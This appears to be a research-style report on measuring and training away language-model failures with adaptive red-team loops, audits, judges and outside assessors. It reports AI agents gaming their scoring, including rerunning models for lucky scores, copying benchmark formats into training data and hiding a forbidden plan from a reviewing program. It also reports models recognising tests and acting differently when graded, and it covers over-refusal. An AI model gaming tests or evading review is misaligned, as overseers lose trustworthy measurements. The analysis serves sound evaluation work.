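It then takes the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting level scores zero overall. The agents are given the names of the benchmarks that count but have no access to the test questions.

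Two further tests lie outside this search. One is a benchmark hidden from the agents. The other is Petri, an auditing tool in which a model invents new scenarios and tries over several turns to provoke the unwanted behaviour. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to report, so it is part of the selection. They kept Petri as the final test. This separation is stronger than in A3, where one agent wrote both the training and held-out queries.

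The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and the methods chosen for the final test did better under Petri on almost every problem. A search guided by benchmark scores can therefore produce improvements that carry over to other tests.

The number of benchmarks used for scoring seems to matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others in the suite, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning it made the model worse on the second. In three larger runs on jailbreaks, each scored on a single benchmark, the winning methods also improved results on that benchmark but hardly changed the average on the others.

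For two problems, Chen and colleagues also used Petri to audit methods from different positions in the ranking. These audits show how much of a high score in the ranking carries over to Petri, where scores run from 1 to 10 and lower is safer.

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
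| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement under Petri came between the bottom and middle methods. From the middle to the top, the benchmark score kept rising but the audit results barely changed. Four methods per problem are too few to tell whether progress stopped or merely slowed. The worst method for reducing deception had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model more deceptive than before training.

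When many models are tested, part of the highest score is luck. Suppose 150 equally good models are each tested on a separate set of 200 questions and have a 50% chance of passing each question. The standard error of each score is 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 150 scores will be about 9 points above the true 50% on average. Chen and colleagues ran all their methods on the same tests, which reduces the differences due to luck, but they still warn that the best of roughly 150 results is biased upwards. A safety loop that tests many training settings and reports the best checkpoint has the same problem.

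A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent reran the same model so that noise might produce a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed proposals. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its problem, through a lucky repeat, and none became a reported result. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots. Even without cheating, a loop can benefit from luck in much the same way by testing many nearly identical versions.

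Passing the side-effect checks can also mislead. Every reported method lowered the score on a test of following instructions, by as much as 12 points, yet all of them passed. With 200 questions, the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so a method could pass despite a substantial decline.

Petri stops being an outside test once the search uses it for scoring. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and scoring them with Petri. The best solution reached 65%, close to the 72% of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Because the 65% is the best of many scores on the test that guided the search, it probably overstates how close that solution came to the released model.

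### Choosing tests adaptively without this bias

Adaptive selection can improve measurement when its purpose is to estimate a rate. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced methods for choosing which test examples to label according to how much they should improve the estimate of a model's loss. It reports much more precise estimates with fewer labels. The model is no longer being trained, so one test can't change what the next one measures. The selection probabilities are also known, so the LURE estimator can correct for the uneven selection.

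The running example shows how this differs from a search for failures. Before training, the most efficient division of 1,000 tests put about 66% on ordinary questions, 29% on role-play and 5% on the rare language. After training, role-play fails much less often, and the best division becomes about 85%, 8% and 7%. If the developer doesn't know this and keeps the old division, the weighted estimate still averages 1.49%, but its standard error is 0.37 percentage points instead of the best possible 0.33. A plain random sample would have a standard error of 0.38.

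Outdated information about the model therefore makes active testing somewhat less precise, but it doesn't bias the result. In the loop, the same outdated information made a failure rate of 1.49% appear to be 1.0%. With 1,000 active tests before training and 1,000 after, the true fall of 1.71 percentage points would be about three times its standard error, enough to establish that the model had improved.

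The estimate still applies only to the pool the tests come from, and it is reliable only if the judge's error rate is small compared with the failure rate.

### When the model recognises a test

Every calculation so far assumes that a model responds the same way to a prompt from a tester as to one from a user. The assumption fails if the model can tell testers from users. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor an answer, rather than only about the task. Another model measures it by reading Sol's written reasoning and looking for such passages.

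OpenAI found more metagaming in Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests. It was especially common on impossible coding tasks but extremely rare in the sampled ChatGPT and internal coding conversations. This is another reason to test on material drawn from real use, since a model may recognize artificial tests as tests. OpenAI suggests treating a test on which the model shows metagaming much like a test whose questions leaked into the training data.

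Recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's measured failure rate. The model may behave well because it expects a grade, which hides failures that users will meet. It may also act carelessly because it thinks the situation is a toy exercise, which produces failures that would not occur in use. Some metagaming is harmless. For example, if a test checks only whether the model can write in capital letters, it makes little difference whether the model mentions a grader.

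Adaptive training could itself teach the model to recognise test prompts. Suppose an automated attacker writes the role-play prompts in a recognisable style, and the model learns to refuse anything in that style but still fails on 20% of the role-play prompts that users write. The failure rate measured inside the loop could show the same fall from 18.1% to 1.0%, while the true rate stayed at 3.2%. The loop would then also test role-play less, because the failures there would seem to have gone.

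Reading the model's reasoning reveals only the recognition that the model writes down. OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not stay legible as training continues, so less visible metagaming doesn't necessarily mean less recognition. Over Sol's training, visible metagaming fell significantly in some tests, but in the training tasks it varied widely and rose slightly overall.

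## Safeguards for adaptive red-team pipelines

No single safeguard corrects all the distortions described so far. A random sample gives a developer a fair estimate of the failure rate but few failures to train on, while a wider search finds more failures but doesn't show how common they are. The table lists the main safeguards in the order a developer would set them up.

| Safeguard | Distortion it addresses | Evidence |
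|---|---|---|
| Audit sample kept out of training | Failure rates that describe the loop's tests instead of expected use | Sampling theory that needs few assumptions |
| Random picks with logged probabilities | Prompts that the search can never reach | Proofs, and small experiments outside safety |
| Quotas by category and cluster | Groups that the search misses by chance | Experiments with text classifiers |
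| Several attackers and target models | Data limited to one kind of attack or one model's weaknesses | Strong on the problem, weaker on the remedy |
| Separate judge, checked by people | Missed failures and false alarms | Documented judge errors, and partial success with outside judges in a medical experiment |
| Tests split by origin and kind of attack | Scores inflated by near-copies of training prompts | Experiments in which models resisted familiar attacks but not others |
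| Matched acceptable prompts | Over-refusal | Direct test in ARES |
| Old failures kept as tests | Forgetting | Established practice |
| New search for each model | Data aimed at an old model's weaknesses | Studies of which failures recur |

### An audit sample drawn before the search

Before the search starts, the developer writes down which mix of prompts the safety claim covers and randomly draws an audit sample from that mix. The developer never uses the sampled prompts to train the model or to choose between versions of it.

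In the running example, before any training, the pool of 100,000 prompts contains 500 failing prompts in the rarely used language. A random prompt has a 0.5% chance of being one of them, so the probability that n random prompts include none of them is 0.995ⁿ.

| Audit prompts | Expected failures of all kinds | Standard error of the failure rate | Chance of no failing prompt from the language group |
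|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.76 points | 61% |
| 300 | 9.6 | 1.02 points | 22% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.56 points | 0.7% |

An audit of 100 prompts would probably miss the group that the loop missed. An audit of 1,000 would contain about five failures from that group, which is enough to reveal the problem but not to measure it well, because only about ten of the prompts would be in that language.

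The developer can reuse the same audit prompts before and after training, because the model never trains on them. If each prompt either always fails or always passes, reusing them makes the comparison more precise. The fall from 3.2% to 1.49% in the previous section is about 2.5 times its standard error with two separate samples of 1,000 prompts, and about 4.2 times with one sample used twice.

The main drawback is that the developer can't train on the failures the audit finds. The 1,000 audit tests produce about 32 failures, while the loop's 1,000 tests produced 181 usable ones. If the developer does train on the audit failures, they have to replace the whole batch. Dropping only the 32 failures would leave 968 prompts that the model already passes, so the next audit would start from a measured failure rate of zero. Keeping whichever version scores best on the audit also spoils it, because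 the audit then becomes part of the search. One solution is to draw several batches at the start and open a new one for each release.

An audit can also fail because the pool it samples from doesn't match expected use. OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT traffic contained only conversations that OpenAI was permitted to use, and the developer of a new product has no past conversations to sample.

### Random picks and a full log

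During the search, the pipeline picks a small share of its prompts uniformly at random. This gives every prompt in the pool some chance of selection, so the weights described earlier can correct the estimate. With a 10% share, a round of 1,000 tests includes about 100 random picks, and there is a 61% chance that none of them is a failing prompt from the language group. Over ten rounds, that chance drops to 0.7% if the model keeps failing on those prompts.

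The random picks find about 3 failures per round, while the loop's usual rule would have found about 18. The developer misses roughly 15 of 181 failures, a small loss in exchange for reaching the whole pool.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the corrected estimate approaches the true rate as the tests and the pool grow together, provided every remaining prompt's selection probability is at least a fixed fraction of 1/N, where N is the pool size. Picking a share of the tests at random meets this condition, with that share as the fraction. Farquhar and colleagues generally prefer adding randomness, but accept that a developer may sometimes tolerate a small bias to keep a useful selection rule.

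The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that a program writes. It also depends on the pipeline recording the probability of each choice when it makes that choice, because the search state changes with every result.

A complete log entry contains:

- the original request and its selection probability
- the final attack and the program that wrote it
- the model under attack, which is the acquisition model if the item enters the training data
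- every answer, including acceptable ones, with the judge's verdict

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that flawed comparisons of attack success rates often can't be repaired afterwards without very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't enough. Storing logs costs little, but a log of working attacks is dangerous if it leaks. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict access rules for this reason.

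### Quotas for categories and clusters

A quota sets a minimum number of tests for each category in every round, regardless of earlier results. If the developer in the running example had reserved ten tests for the rarely used language, there would have been a 99.9% chance of at least one failure. Those ten tests would have been more likely to reveal the problem than 1,000 random ones, but only if someone had thought to include that language beforehand.

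Quotas reliably find large weaknesses but often miss small ones. With 25 tests per category, the developer has a 0.4% chance of seeing no failures in a category with a 20% failure rate, but a 78% chance if the rate is 1%. The number of tests needed also rises quickly when failures depend on combinations of categories. Twenty topics, ten languages and ten styles of attack make 2,000 combinations, so a budget of 1,000 tests can't cover each one even once.

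Clustering can find groups that nobody defined in advance. In *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) combined clustering with active learning to train classifiers that recognise risky situations. They collected about 14,000 Reddit posts and used six classes: self-harm, medical advice, legal advice, financial advice, emergencies such as fires or crimes, and harmless posts.

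One study trained a BERT classifier on 150 randomly chosen labelled posts and divided the remaining posts into clusters of similar text. In each of five rounds, it selected 20 posts, drawing from every cluster those for which the classifier's predictions were least certain. A person labelled them, and GPT-3.5 wrote five variations of each. The 100 selected posts and their 500 variations gave 600 new examples.

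For comparison, the researchers built three more sets of 600 posts: one chosen at random, one by uncertainty without clusters, and one with Core-Set, which looks for examples unlike those already chosen. They trained the original classifier and four others on each set. The table gives the number of emergency examples in each set and the classifiers' F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of relevant posts it finds, and the scores here are averaged over the six classes with equal weight.

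| | Random | Uncertainty | Core-Set | Uncertainty within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency examples | 12 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| BERT cased, which chose the posts | 63.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| BERT uncased | 66.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| RoBERTa | 67.2 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
| DistilBERT cased | 57.5 | 63.9 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| DistilBERT uncased | 65.4 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 70.0 |

The data transferred well to three of the four other classifiers, which gained between 4.4 and 7.6 points over random selection, more than the classifier used to choose the posts. The fourth lost 0.4 points. Adding clustering to uncertainty-based selection improved all five classifiers. Core-Set, which selects for variety, selected no emergencies, so selecting for variety doesn't guarantee that a rare class appears.

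However, all five classifiers are closely related, and Hassan and colleagues built each dataset only once. Since every post came with five variations, the difference between 12 and 30 emergency examples is about three original posts. The task was also to recognise a topic, and topics are easier to cluster than the ways a chatbot can fail.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, discussed earlier, also supports selecting safety training data for coverage, though its method didn't use clusters of text.

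### Estimating how much is still unseen

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. It needs a random sample of failures that people have sorted into kinds. If n₁ of the n failures are the only one of their kind, then

P(next failure is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / n

Suppose random audits have found 200 failures, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind. The next failure the audits find then has about a 12/200 = 6% chance of being of a new kind.

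To see why, set aside one of the 200 failures at random. There is a 12 in 200 chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 199, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen only those. Because all the failures came from the same random process, the next one is in almost the same position. In symbols, if kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all failures, the expected value of n₁/n is

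Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is exactly the probability that one failure belongs to a kind missing from the n − 1 others.

At a failure rate of 3.2%, collecting 200 failures takes about 6,250 random prompts. If each failure has a 6% chance of being an unseen kind, about one prompt in 500 would fail in an unseen way. The estimate is rough, because luck could easily have produced 8 or 16 lone failures instead of 12, and it depends on how finely people sort the failures. It also doesn't measure how severe the unseen failures are or how many kinds there are, since the 6% could be one fairly common kind or a hundred rare ones.

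The Good–Turing estimate is unreliable when an adaptive loop has found the failures. After finding one failure, the loop looks for similar ones, so few failures remain the only one of their kind. In the running example, the loop's 181 failures consist of 180 role-play prompts and one ordinary question. If the developer counts each of the three groups as a kind, the estimate is 1/181, or 0.6%. The actual share is 16%, because 500 of the pool's 3,200 failures are in the language group, which the loop never tested.

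The estimate can also be too high. An attacker that earns a bonus for novelty may abandon each kind of failure after one success. Almost every failure would then be the only one of its kind, and the estimate would be close to 100% even if the attacker had already found nearly everything.

If the developer applied the estimate only to failures from the loop's random picks, collecting 200 of them would take more than 60 rounds, because random picks produce about three failures per round. The model would keep changing during those rounds.

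### Several attackers and several targets

The pipeline should use several attackers, because Yun and colleagues found that a model that resists one can still fail against others. Using several also lets the developer compare what each attacker finds.

The overlap between two attackers' findings can be used to estimate how many kinds of failure both have missed. If attacker A finds 100 kinds, attacker B finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, then B has found 40% of A's kinds. If B has also found 40% of all kinds, there are 80/0.4 = 200 in total. The two attackers together have found 140, which leaves 60 missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but attackers tend to find the same easy failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The estimate of 60 is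 therefore best treated as a minimum.

Splitting a fixed budget of 1,000 tests among four attackers leaves each with 250, which may be too few for a method that learns slowly. Attackers rewarded by the same judge also share its blind spots, even if their methods differ.

To reduce dependence on a single acquisition model, the pipeline can send each successful attack to two or three other models and record which of them fail. Failures that several models share are better candidates for a dataset meant to last, since attacks tailored to one model often don't work on the next. Each additional model adds one more answer to generate and judge per attack. Keeping only the shared failures would be a mistake, because it would discard weaknesses specific to the model about to be deployed.

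### A judge that people check

If the model that writes the attacks also judges the answers, a harm that it doesn't recognise never enters the data. OpenAI's early work shows how easily one model can end up in both roles. Ahmad and colleagues report that human red-teamers found weaknesses in the image generator DALL-E 3, GPT-4 expanded their prompts into a larger test set, and a GPT-4 classifier judged whether requests that broke the rules had been handled properly. Using a different model as the judge would now be an inexpensive improvement.

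A separate judge still makes mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its accuracy for each target model and each attack method. They cite cases where judges counted made-up or empty answers as successful attacks, and evidence that models favour their own output. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may produce more garbled answers, and so more false alarms, than attacks in plain language.

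If the developer knows the judge's error rates, a little algebra removes their effect on the average. The earlier formula for the expected attack success rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The running example's judge catches 90% of real failures (TPR) and wrongly flags 2% of good answers (FPR). In an audit of the original model, it would flag 4.8% of answers on average, and the correction gives a failure rate of (4.8 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 3.2%. But if the FPR were 3%, the same measurement would imply a true rate of 2.1%. At low failure rates, the estimate depends heavily on the FPR, which the developer can find only by having people read many good answers.

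The main burden is the amount of reading. In an audit of 1,000 prompts, people can review all 48 or so flagged answers, of which about 29 are real failures. The judge missed three more failures among the 950 or so unflagged answers, and a random check of 200 unflagged answers would find none of the three about half the time. Failures that human red-teamers recognised by reading the answers themselves are a better test of what the judge misses. Failures from the loop can't test this, because the judge has already caught all of them.

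Checking whether training has changed the judge's errors takes even more work. People would need to read about 1,100 good answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 2% to 4%.

Human review can fail too. Ahmad and colleagues point out that as models give more sophisticated answers, reviewers need more expertise to judge the risk. A second reader and a written definition of failure help with disputed cases, but they can't make up for a lack of expertise.

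### Tests that training can't have seen

Suppose an attacker produces 1,000 successful prompts by writing 50 variations on each of 20 ideas. If the developer randomly assigns 80% of them to training and 20% to testing, every idea will almost certainly appear in both sets. The model could then score well on the test just by recognising familiar ideas in new wording.

Splitting the data by origin puts everything that descends from one seed prompt in either the training set or the test set. The developer can also split by kind, which keeps whole ideas or attack methods out of training, by holding out 4 of the 20 ideas, all the attacks from one program, and a set of attacks written by people. ReSI's test with X-Teaming, an attack that had supplied no training data, is a good example of holding out an attack method.

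A red-team test is less precise than its size suggests when many of its prompts are based on the same idea, because those prompts tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per idea and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 200 prompts come from four ideas, with 50 prompts each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, and the test provides about as much information as 13 independent prompts. Testing more ideas with fewer variations of each would be more informative.

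The split can also leak. An attacker may rediscover a held-out idea starting from another seed, or a public attack may have appeared in the model's earlier training data. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until the held-out score improves will eventually fit the model to the held-out attacks.

### Matched acceptable prompts

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak research equates a safe response with a refusal. A pipeline built on that definition rewards a model for refusing too much. To counter this, the developer can pair each failure with a similar but harmless request, as Gu and colleagues did for StepSafe. In ARES, leaving such harmless requests out of training nearly doubled wrongful refusals.

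Even a small amount of over-refusal affects many users. In the running example, training removes 1,710 failures. If it also made the model refuse another 1% of ordinary questions, 900 acceptable prompts in the pool would go unanswered. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the failures are, but the developer can decide only after measuring both the failures removed and the refusals added.

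Writing and checking the pairs takes work, and some requests don't have a clear acceptable version. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful political prompts and considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Borderline requests make poor training pairs because the model gets a firm answer to a question people haven't settled.

Pairs also cover only prompts similar to known failures. In the running example, almost all of them would be about role-play, so the developer should also measure wrongful refusals on the audit sample. Both prompts in a pair have to go into the same set, either training or test, or the test set will again contain near-copies of training prompts.

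### Old failures and new searches

Ahmad and colleagues describe turning red-teamers' findings into tests that OpenAI can repeat quickly and cheaply on later models. Such regression tests can detect forgetting. The developer should keep some versions of each failure out of training, because otherwise a model may pass by recognising the exact prompt.

The collection takes more computing time to run if it only grows. With 181 new failures per round, it would reach 1,810 prompts after ten rounds, and sampling 20 answers to each would mean generating 36,200 answers per release. If the model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, 20 answers would still miss the failure in 36% of cases. The developer can reduce the work by removing near-duplicates and running the full set only before major releases.

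For a successor model, the pipeline should start a new search instead of reusing the old failure profile. Suppose the developer replaces the original model in the running example with the successor described earlier, which fails on 2% of role-play prompts and 3% of ordinary questions. If the pipeline carried over its record of 180 failures in 900 role-play tests, it would need more than 15,000 further role-play tests before its estimated role-play failure rate fell to 3%. Until then, it would wrongly treat role-play as the greater weakness.

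A random sample of 1,000 prompts would correct this much faster. On average, it would contain 27 failing ordinary questions, about two failing role-play prompts and five failing prompts in the rare language. The new search could start from those results and use the old failures as a small additional set of seeds, since the earlier transfer experiments found that some failures recur.

### Future attacks and rare disasters

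One objection to this design is that nobody knows the target distribution of future attacks. Attackers change their methods when a defence improves, so a sample of last month's traffic won't contain next month's jailbreak. Another objection is that random audits rarely detect the failures that matter most. By the 3/p rule, it takes about 3 million random tests to reliably find a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

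Both objections are correct, but they apply when an audit is the only measure of safety. A developer can instead report separate results for ordinary use and for determined attackers.

The audit estimates the failure rate in ordinary use, with a margin of error. If it also reports the rate for each group, the developer can update the overall rate when usage changes, without running new tests. For example, after the training in the previous section, the model fails on 1.49% of the pool. If prompts in the rare language grew from 1% to 2% of use, replacing ordinary questions, the overall rate would rise to 1.98%.

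For determined attackers, the developer reports what an attacker with stated knowledge, access and number of attempts can achieve. This doesn't require guessing how common such attackers are. The threat model of Chouldechova and colleagues includes a distribution of harmful goals, but the developer can choose that distribution to reflect the harms that matter most. The result applies only to the methods tried, so the developer has to repeat the search as new methods appear.

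Combining the failure rates for attacks and ordinary use would hide the danger of attacks. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, attacks add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Yet a single successful attack might cause more harm than all the ordinary failures together.

For the most severe harms, an example of a failure is more useful than a failure rate, because one confirmed failure is enough to justify a repair. A search that finds none shows only that those attackers failed with that budget. A developer could test the search by training a known weakness into a copy of the model and checking whether the attackers find it. If they do, the search can detect a weakness of that kind, though a real one may be harder to find.

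### Outside assessment

A developer can follow all these steps and still miss the failures that its own attackers and judges miss. It also has an interest in good results, and Ahmad and colleagues list reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest as one reason to bring in independent experts. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, on quite different terms.

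Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six has company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

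*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. A review of a company's report can find weak arguments, but it can't find failures that the company's own search missed.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR's part comes closest to an independent search for missed failures. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities and runs its own searches within agreed limits.

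*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. The review could reveal categories that the tests leave out. But the agreement covers only selected tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. An assessor who sees an unrepresentative selection has the same problem as a developer who looks only at the loop's log. Letting the assessor draw a random sample of test transcripts would reduce this problem.

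OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment for the work.

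Redactions can also make the published evidence unrepresentative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on those points, but they at least know where the gaps are, because METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

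Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

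OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, while METR's reports on Anthropic have covered misalignment and the pace of AI research. How often a model fails in ordinary use is a separate question, which an outside team could answer with a random audit. The team would draw the sample itself, keep the prompts from the developer and have its own people check the judge. It could also choose the held-out attackers. The developer would then be unable to train on the test, even by accident.
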